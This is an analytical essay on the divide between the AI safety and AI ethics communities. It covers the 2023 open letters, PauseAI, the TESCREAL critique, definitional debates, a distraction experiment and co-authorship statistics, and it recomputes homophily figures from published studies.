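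Even if warnings about AI were proven to contribute sometimes to violence, whether people should stop giving them would still depend on whether the danger is real. Staying silent about a real danger could lead to far more deaths than a rare attack would, though warnings about an imaginary one frighten people for nothing. In either case, speakers can avoid language that makes violence sound reasonable.

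### PauseAI between insiders and the public

PauseAI presents itself as the link between experts and the public. In its statement, it says that leading researchers and most of the public already want caution, but that agreement alone does not produce laws, and that organised public participation is "the gap PauseAI fills". It also defends "the broader movement for AI safety" against commentators who used the attack to discredit the movement, and so counts itself as part of it. PauseAI has financial ties to the movement too, as its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute.

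Some professionals would rather not have a mass movement speak for them. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that AI safety's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. He also fears that a movement trying to satisfy everyone would drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will respond to whichever constituencies organise, so it will leave out the concerns of a community that avoids politics.

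The attack made PauseAI's position harder. The group condemned it, siding with the professionals against some of its angriest potential recruits, who were cheering online. Elmore already vets volunteers and tightly controls the group's messages to avoid association with extreme views. That should reassure legislators, but it could make it harder for the group to absorb large numbers of newcomers.

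Professional organisations have excluded people for their language alone. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach the public. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the AI labs and "burn them down". The center said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. He now runs his own nonprofit, which warns the public about extinction, and still describes the danger in dramatic terms.

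## Public statements and interviews: how AI safety and AI ethics define each other

Protest groups disowned people whose words or actions endangered their reputation. AI ethics researchers are a different kind of outsider because they are rivals who claim expertise in the same subject. Both they and the AI safety community tell governments and journalists what is dangerous about AI, and each has reasons to call the other's advice poor.

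### Before the letters

In 2016, people from both traditions worked at Google. Some of its researchers helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Margaret Mitchell joined to study the harms and risks of AI as the company developed it. With the support of Google executives, she started the Ethical AI team and hired Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. Mitchell (2024) told a US Senate committee that collecting more training data tended to reproduce the biases in that data instead of giving a fuller picture. Both traditions were studying how AI systems cause harm that their designers never intended, though sharing an employer does not show that they cooperated.

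Gebru's first public fight was with Google, not with the AI safety community. She had joined the company in 2018 to change the system from within, according to Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, and it dismissed her abruptly. The dispute was over "Stochastic Parrots", a paper she and Mitchell wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper compared language models to parrots that string likely words together without understanding them, and warned against building ever larger models. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research outside the big companies. From that position, the AI safety community could easily look like part of the problem, because it had friends, donors and former colleagues in those companies.

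### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) collected 31,810 signatures. The first two of its opening questions concerned fairly familiar harms, machines flooding the media with propaganda and automating away all the jobs. The next two concerned nonhuman minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation. As evidence that AI poses profound risks, the institute cited twelve works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Stochastic Parrots".

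Mitchell and her co-authors did not welcome the citation. She told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer (*That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

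In a joint reply on 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named three: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute public information, and power is becoming concentrated among a few people. They blamed longtermism for directing attention to hypothetical risks. They also thought talk of "digital minds" misleads people into trusting chatbots and lets the companies that build them escape responsibility.

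The reply is only partly fair to the letter, which did mention propaganda, lost jobs and "unelected tech leaders". But the institute presented the first two as questions about what society should allow, while Gebru and her co-authors described things companies had already done. The letter did not mention the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems, or the artists whose work companies use without permission.

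The two documents have more in common than the quarrel suggests. The institute asked for watermarks on AI-generated material, outside audits and legal liability for harm. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted by Fox Business (*Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which the letter had not asked for. They rejected the advice to give society time to "adapt" because it implied that the companies' plans could not be changed.

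On the same day, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) denied that the institute was unconcerned about present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. It cited the institute's support for the EU's AI Act and called the present and future problems "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also said that the institute's staff had written the letter after consulting the heads of several AI nonprofits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories saw the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

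Another letter in May came from 16 women and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) summarises their complaint that journalists relied on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most famous scientists, had left Google the week before to warn about the technology. The signatories criticised former technology executives who became "fly-by-night activists" after profiting from the systems they had helped to build.

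### The extinction statement

The next AI safety statement gave critics much less to disagree with because it did not propose a pause or any other policy. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence call to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to help them do so.

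When the center put Turing Award winners and company chiefs on one list, it was claiming scientific authority for a worry that many academics had considered fringe. Gieryn calls this kind of boundary work expansion. In its press release, the center also counted ethicists among the signatories, so it did not present ethics as the opposing side.

Critics questioned whether the authority was scientific. In August, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023) contrasted "grounded science" about real harms with "glorified press releases about existential risks". *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and critics in the *Washington Post* compared the claims to a religion. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) objected more modestly that a risk can be "societal-scale" without threatening anyone's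 existence. Its writer was more worried that AI would slowly weaken society, as social media had.

*Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to *Nature*, defends discussion of existential risk. Its title summarizes a rule of ordinary risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should start to take it seriously. The rule is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unproven danger deserves no discussion. It doesn't settle how much attention the danger should get, because it gives no way to compare a small chance of extinction with a certainty of wrongful arrests.

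Some people refused to choose between AI safety and AI ethics. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, signed a statement against AI harms alongside Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes her and a working group she belonged to as saying that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention".

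### TESCREAL

In April 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the AI safety community's ideas in a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older or smaller movements that hope technology will transform human beings and spread intelligence through space. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven share people and ideas, inherit their ambition to improve humanity from twentieth-century eugenics, and now drive the race to build AGI. The paper appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study of the AI safety community.

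A similar argument had appeared within days of the pause letter, when Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that critics traced longtermism to the eugenics movement. The letter had given eugenics as an example of a potentially catastrophic technology that society had paused. Gebru and colleagues objected in a footnote that eugenics had done real harm and was still doing so.

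James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing form of transhumanism, compared the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory in 2023. They objected that it lumps together people with very different politics. Survey evidence supports this for effective altruists, because about as many of them gave high priority to global health in 2024 as to AI. TESCREAL is also an imposed identity, since no movement had ever called itself that, whereas rationalists and effective altruists chose their own names.

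Gebru and Torres can reply that movements may influence one another without agreeing, and these movements do share people and money. But the history they describe is weak evidence about AI risk. If some transhumanists admired eugenics, that is a reason to examine whose lives longtermists count as valuable, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can control a very capable machine.

The paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but an AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so nobody can specify the conditions for testing it. Gebru and Torres would prefer that companies build systems with narrow, defined purposes. Many AI safety researchers would accept the premise about testing, which is close to their own reason for worrying about AGI.

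### Claims, counterclaims and real disagreements

Each side's public description of itself stresses what the other supposedly lacks:

| Community | What its members claim | What critics on the other side attribute to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Technical rigour and a willingness to plan for the worst outcomes | Speculation, hype that suits AI companies, and the outlook of rich men |
| AI ethics | Evidence of harm that is already happening, and the voices of those affected | Attention only to smaller, familiar harms, and methods that are too soft |

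AI ethics researchers did much of their boundary work in open letters that named their opponents. Neither AI safety statement of 2023 criticised AI ethics, and the pause letter cited AI ethics research. AI safety researchers more often leave AI ethics out through how they define their own field and what they fund. A refused grant can do more damage than an insult because it is a social boundary in Lamont and Molnár's sense, whereas an open letter draws only a symbolic one.

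The two sides' underlying disagreement is about how capable AI will become. In their 2023 reply, Gebru and her co-authors called powerful digital minds imaginary, a claim that looks less plausible now that AI systems have become far more capable. The reply's complaints about labour, data and power are unaffected because they didn't depend on AI being weak.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also disagree about evidence. A researcher can count the people a facial-recognition system misidentifies, but nobody can document human extinction before it happens. Someone who accepts only documented harms has therefore ruled out extinction before looking at the arguments, but people can justify almost any priority if any story about the future counts as evidence.

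The hardest disagreement to resolve may be over who should have power over AI. The pause letter called on AI companies and independent experts to write safety rules together, and on governments to step in if the companies would not pause. Gebru and colleagues wanted migrants at digitally policed borders, gig workers and artists to have a say, and did not trust academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to speak for them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July 2026 statement in which employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The same objection could apply to this statement, because its signatories work for the companies that profit from the technology, although they also know it better than almost anyone.

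### Should research on bias count as AI safety?

Definitions of safety have legal consequences. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet the standards of one but not the other. Wang regards "AI safety" as a boundary object, a term that different groups share but interpret differently. One example of its use is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil rights and lost jobs as well as biological weapons.

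In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a single broad definition of AI safety as preventing or reducing harm. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, would include research on privacy, misinformation and bias. They distinguish the concept people think they use from the one that actually guides them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini support their claim that a narrower concept guides the field with a collection of definitions and mission statements. Wikipedia defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. An influential paper on machine-learning safety emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks". The AI Alignment Forum says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest danger civilisation has ever faced. These examples show that the narrower meaning is common in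 prominent places, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose them by hand and did not count how often researchers use each meaning. Some of the writers may also have been describing a specialty within AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider this possibility for one text about "AGI safety" and reject it.

They also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That definition would exclude both bias research that relies on interviews or history and Bostrom's philosophical arguments about superintelligence, so it doesn't suit even the people who worry most about extinction.

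They give two reasons for preferring the broad meaning. First, it better explains what the field's existing projects have in common, since most technical work uses present-day models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. Second, they think the broad meaning would reduce more harm. Under the narrow meaning, a researcher who experiments on today's models has to add a claim that the results will carry over to future, more dangerous systems. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that already believed in catastrophic risk would be likely to add that claim and get credit for doing AI safety.

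They propose changes that would affect people's careers:

- Conferences and journals should publish research on social and catastrophic harms together.
- AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.
- Funders should consider projects that do not mention catastrophe.
- Governments that want advice on AI safety should hear from experts on both kinds of harm.

One objection is that a definition this broad includes everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that much research on the ethics of AI isn't about reducing harm. A philosopher might ask whether a company has any right to make decisions about people's lives, even if it makes them well. Others study what justice requires for people whom an AI system has already harmed. This answer limits the definition but somewhat weakens the case for merging the two fields. Power and justice are central to AI ethics, as the reply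 to the pause letter shows. The broad AI safety field would therefore include research on bias but leave out some of the reasons people do it, and an AI ethics researcher might see the merger as a takeover.

A second objection is that work on catastrophes may lose money and attention if AI safety has to cover every harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm most effectively, though they suspect it would not.

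That reply assumes that funders can compare the two. A community that always chose the most effective projects would, almost by definition, prevent the most harm. But funders have to guess, and they may prefer projects with measurable results, which would favour bias research even if the risk of catastrophe were high. A separate budget for catastrophic risks would protect against that mistake without requiring anyone to say that bias research isn't AI safety.

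### How false is the binary?

In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace much of the public conflict to the pause letter and think commentators have exaggerated the conflict. They find goodwill on both sides and a wider range of opinion than two camps can represent. They compare the split to partisan sorting, in which people's views on separate questions line up with their group. Sorting makes opponents easier to stereotype and leaves fewer people who can explain one side to the other. Politicisation of this kind had already damaged responses to climate change and the Covid pandemic.

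Bristow and colleagues recommend that people become "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other side. Gebru and her co-authors did this when they endorsed some of the pause letter's recommendations, but the insults made a better story for journalists. Bristow and colleagues also suggest that institutions assign different concerns to different teams or departments. This is almost the opposite of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice to abolish separate ethics and safety teams. Separate teams guarantee that each concern has some staff, but merging them makes it harder for either group to ignore the other.

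The division between AI safety and AI ethics may be a fair description of who works with whom, since studies of co-authorship find two largely separate groups. It is a poor description of what people believe, because someone who never writes a paper with anyone from the other side may still agree with half of what that side says.

### What researchers say about working across the divide

Interviews and surveys reach people who do not sign open letters. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about their views on research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. They also interviewed 17 of the 93. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which both communities attend. Of those surveyed, 32 did mostly technical research, 26 studied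 AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on philosophical or other normative questions.

In every group, people valued such research more than they practised it. In the survey, they also rated four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. On average, they rated both of these as high risk and considered biased decisions more imminent. The groups hardly differed on how serious the risks were. At least in this sample, technical and social researchers did not generally consider each other's problem trivial.

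Technical researchers saw less advantage than social researchers did in studying people rather than using options such as automated tests. They also collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A social researcher said, in effect, that you can learn a lot from only ten people by asking careful questions.

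Some of the reasons were practical. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost $300,000. Other reasons were about status. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because colleagues might think she was "just here because I'm a woman". A doctoral student with a purely technical adviser planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence".

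The sample probably understates the hostility between the communities, because people who want nothing to do with the other side are unlikely to attend a conference designed to bring the two together. Those who agreed to an interview were also likely to favour human research already, as were the authors, who all do it. The label "technical" covers more than AI safety, including computer scientists who measure bias, and most respondents (77 of 93) identified with more than one research area.

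*Abstracted Away* describes in more detail what it is like to feel out of place. Its three authors recorded 16 hours of conversation about their own careers and analysed the notes for common themes. For an assignment in an introductory data science course, they had to remove unusual patients from medical records before predicting insurance risk. They realised that this rule would have removed people like themselves. Students had to discuss the ethics of this and then carry on regardless. Later, when they worried about military uses of computer vision, senior researchers warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in a lab.

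They explain these experiences through abstraction, the habit in computer science of ignoring details that do not matter for the task. They object to deciding which details matter without considering the people affected, though not to abstraction in general. They realized they shared this discomfort while walking back to work together after a discussion of the TESCREAL paper. In Taylor and Whittier's terms, they were developing a group consciousness, much as feminists had done by comparing their lives.

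Three people's memories cannot show how common such treatment is, and the paper does not claim that they can. The episodes concern computer science as a whole, not the AI safety community, which suggests that some critics of AI safety formed their identity in an older conflict and then came to see AI safety as the same kind of opponent. AI safety researchers also think of themselves as outsiders, because they remember mainstream academics dismissing them as fringe, so each group can see the other as part of the establishment.

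### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many of the critics' statements include the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

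The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. "Significant" means statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | not asked | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
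| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the critics, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger American sample. The first study is evidence against them, because people who read about extinction also became slightly more worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

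Members of the AI safety community liked the finding but not its presentation. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, called it "beyond obnoxious" that Hoes had announced the paper with the phrase "sci-fi doom". The post also argued that her apparent lack of sympathy made the result more credible, which is fair, because a researcher inclined to dismiss existential risk had little reason to report a finding in its favor.

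The experiments are good evidence about how a few headlines affect people's opinions within minutes, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

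Warnings about extinction may not even compete well for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot imagine themselves in the scenario. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern.

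Funding and policy need to be considered separately from public opinion, because a few donors and officials can change their priorities while the public's stay the same. Grants for alignment research reduce the money for bias research only if the funder would otherwise have spent it there. A donor from the effective altruism movement might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. Displacement is more plausible for a government research agency with a fixed AI budget, or for a graduate student who can write only one thesis. Bo and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute have offered grants specifically for alignment. These grants show that the funders wanted to support alignment research, but they don't show what the funders would otherwise have supported.

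There are policy examples on both sides. SB 1047 addressed catastrophes but not discrimination. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which owed much to fears about the most advanced AI, Vice President Kamala Harris talked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs. "Is that not existential for her?" Harris asked, in a passage that Wang quotes.

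The Future of Life Institute has also worked more visibly on present harms since the pause letter. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for laws against both current and future dangers, and in March 2026 it agreed to help Florida train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. The institute may have meant what it said in 2023 about caring for both, or it may have learned which harms voters care about. Either way, its work on extinction did not stop it from working on present harms. Researchers would have to compare other funders' and governments' budgets, hearings and bills before and after 2023 to find out whether they made a trade-off between the two.

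## Publication data: how separate AI safety and AI ethics research is

Two studies of publication records measure how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work, one by co-authorship and the other by the topics of their papers.

### How Roytburg and Miller classified papers and authors

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were general ones on machine learning or language processing. The others were AIES, FAccT and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

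The researchers first kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping only papers whose main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics. This second step was needed because, in a test on 75 unrelated papers, the safety terms wrongly matched 41% and the ethics terms 56%. The two steps left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

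The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper's score is the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 3/4. A score of 1 means "pure safety", 0 means "pure ethics", and anything in between means "mixed". 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and only 609 (9.5%) were mixed. Authors' scores use the same formula, applied to all their papers combined.

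Roytburg and Miller then built a network by linking any two people who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper, which removed 78% of authors. Of the 4,564 who remained, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed, meaning they had used terms from both lists. Even a single stray term was enough to make someone mixed.

### What 83.1% homophily means

Roytburg and Miller define homophily as the share of co-authorship ties that join two people in the same category, and found that it was 83.1%. That sounds like a deep divide, but many ties would fall within a group even if people chose their co-authors at random. If a share *s* of authors work on safety and the rest on ethics, a random tie joins two safety authors with probability *s*² and two ethics authors with probability (1 − *s*)². The expected homophily is the sum:

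*s*² + (1 − *s*)²

If people were paired at random, 50% of pairs would be within the same group when two groups are equal in size. With an 80/20 split, the share would be 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, because people in the large group would mostly meet each other. In *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) call this expected share baseline homophily and any excess over it inbreeding homophily. They warn that even the excess does not prove that people prefer their own kind, since it may come from working in the same places.

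The raw percentage of citations that stay within a field can be misleading, as an example from biology shows. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026) studied articles that simulate populations of individual animals, people or cells. Ecology articles gave 83% of their citations to other ecology articles, and cancer articles gave 69% to other cancer articles. But ecology was so large that assigning the field labels at random would have produced about 58–65%, compared with only 2–5% for cancer. Relative to chance, cancer articles therefore cited their own field much more than ecology articles did.

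Roytburg and Miller's network had 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, a 55/45 split. If ties formed at random, about 51% (0.55² + 0.45²) would be within a field and 49% would cross between fields. In the actual network, 83.1% were within a field and about 17% crossed, about a third as many crossings as expected. With an 80/20 split, the same 83.1% would have meant about half as many crossings as expected.

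This calculation ignores the mixed authors, who make up half the network. Under the labelling rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have to contain only safety terms and only ethics terms. Any tie between the fields must therefore involve someone with a mixed record.

Roytburg and Miller probably assigned mixed authors to the field they leaned towards, although they do not describe this step. They report that 73.5% of the ties involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. If every author belongs to one of two groups, then for every 100 ties between the fields there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of the 591 ties, or 83.1%, within a field, which exactly matches the published figure. If mixed authors were assigned this way, the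 83.1% covers people who lean towards one field, although Roytburg and Miller describe them as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed a coefficient that corrects for group size:

*r* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The assortativity coefficient is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when the groups are completely separate. For safety and ethics researchers it is (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or about 0.66, which indicates strong separation. Newman calculated 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, and 0.59 for American college football teams, which mostly play others in their own regional conference.

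However, the way authors are labelled pushes the figure up, because a shared safety paper counts towards the "safety" label of everyone who wrote it. In a simple example, every author writes three papers, two co-authors share one of them, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If the shared paper is about safety, each author leans towards safety unless both of their other papers are about ethics, which has a one in four chance. The two co-authors therefore lean the same way with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though nobody chose a co-author by field. If they shared two of their three papers, the probability would be 75%.

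Roytburg and Miller's significance tests do not correct for this. They shuffled the labels among authors or rewired the ties, and either change breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share. The true baseline is above 51%, possibly far above.

### Distances and bridges

Two co-authors are one hop apart, and a co-author's co-author is two hops away. Roytburg and Miller calculated what share of author pairs could reach each other within a given number of hops:

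| Hops | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five hops, 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. Pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be connected, so some of the distance between the fields is due to ethics research itself being loosely connected. Within seven hops, safety–ethics pairs were one percentage point less likely to be connected than the average pair within a field, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

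For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many passed through the best-connected people. The top 5% of authors, around 230 people, were on 88.1% of the chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%. When the paper appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, its abstract still stated that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, although the detailed results concern authors.

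In any large co-authorship network, a professor with dozens of co-authors will be on many of the shortest chains between people who haven't worked together, whatever those people study. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains, so less than two percentage points of their share in the real data is related to safety and ethics.

To see how fragile the connections were, Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors and measured the network again:

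| Authors removed | Homophily | Safety–ethics chains through the top 5% | The same with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Their figures do not support their claim that connectivity drops much faster than in the random comparisons. The share of chains through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 when the labels were shuffled. The rise in homophily is better evidence. It reached 90.7% without the 400 best-connected authors, so the share of ties that cross between the fields fell from 17% to 9%. Well-connected people do seem to contribute more than their share of the joint work, perhaps because someone who writes many papers has more chances to write on both subjects.

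### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers were everything the AIES and FAccT conferences had published since 2018, except proposals for talks and workshops. No conference is devoted to AI safety in the same way, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from individual researchers and a list of 35 groups, including Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research.

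The first analysis compared how often words appeared in each collection. Ethics papers used words about injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition far more often than safety papers did, while safety papers more often used words about catastrophe, adversarial attacks and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared whole papers using a language model that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers rose over the years. They also compared each year's papers with the other field's overall average. Safety papers moved towards the ethics average,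 but ethics papers did not move towards the safety average.

Safety papers may have become more like ethics papers because safety researchers switched from studying agents in simulated environments to studying language models, which produce the stereotypes and falsehoods that ethics researchers were already studying. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike, but that would not easily explain why only one field's papers shifted.

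The last method was coding by hand. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up detailed lists of the risks and remedies that each field discusses, and one of them assigned every paper up to three categories. When an ethics paper fitted a category from the safety list, or a safety paper one from the ethics list, they treated it as a sign of overlap. They describe seven shared risks:

- people cannot understand how AI systems reach their decisions;
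- developers misjudge what a system needs to do or is able to do;
- benchmarks are unreliable, and results are hard to reproduce;
- governance is inadequate, for example because countries do not coordinate;
- developers do not disclose what data they used;
- systems meet conditions unlike their training data;
- people misuse AI deliberately.

The fields often study these problems for different reasons. Ethics researchers want AI systems to be explainable so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want this to prevent failures. Almost nobody in safety wrote about the environmental costs of AI or about employers who manage workers by algorithm, and almost nobody in ethics wrote about systems that improve themselves or secretly cooperate with one another. Ethics research often involves the people an AI system will affect, but safety research hardly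 ever does.

### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of engagement between the fields:

- **Radical confrontation** means trying to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions and show whose evidence counts, but it often turns into personal attacks that drive newcomers away.
- **Disengagement** means refusing to discuss the disagreement, for instance by saying that one prefers to focus on technical work. This keeps the peace but leaves stereotypes of the other side unchallenged.
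- **Compartmentalised coexistence** means sharing conferences and committees while working separately. Both sides get a place, but problems that involve both can go unnoticed.
- **Critical bridging** means stating the disagreements openly and working together where possible, for example by testing an AI system jointly.

The open letters of 2023 contained a lot of confrontation. Coexistence is harder to spot because it can look like cooperation. Roytburg and Miller point out that even the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks in its call for papers.

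Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging AI safety and AI ethics through work on shared problems, rather than by connecting communities or reconciling worldviews. For example, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher who both distrust a benchmark can improve it together without first agreeing about longtermism or social justice, and neither has to repeat work the other has done. Roytburg and Miller suggest a test that a model would pass only if it both resisted jailbreaking (attempts to talk it out of its safeguards) and treated different groups of people fairly.

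This advice is sensible for problems the two fields share. It is less useful when they want incompatible things, such as the same grant or opposite laws, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave such conflicts aside. They do accept that confrontation may sometimes be better, because a compromise can weaken regulation or give a company's safety claims more credit than they deserve.

### How topics can converge while authors stay apart

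The two studies are compatible. Researchers can read one another's papers, borrow methods and take up the same questions without writing a paper together. They may also reach the same questions independently, because they all study the same few language models.

Something similar happened in neuroscience. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) compared about 26,000 neuroscience papers that used AI with 829,000 that did not, from 1970 to 2019. Over time, the two sets of papers came to cite, and be cited by, more similar mixes of disciplines. But neuroscientists who used AI wrote fewer papers with other neuroscientists than chance would predict, and the gap widened until about 2015. AI research in neuroscience also kept its own specialised journals and its roots in computer science, so the ideas had merged only in part.

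In neuroscience, social separation increased over decades even as overlap grew. This is a reason to doubt that shared problems will create the shared community Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope for.

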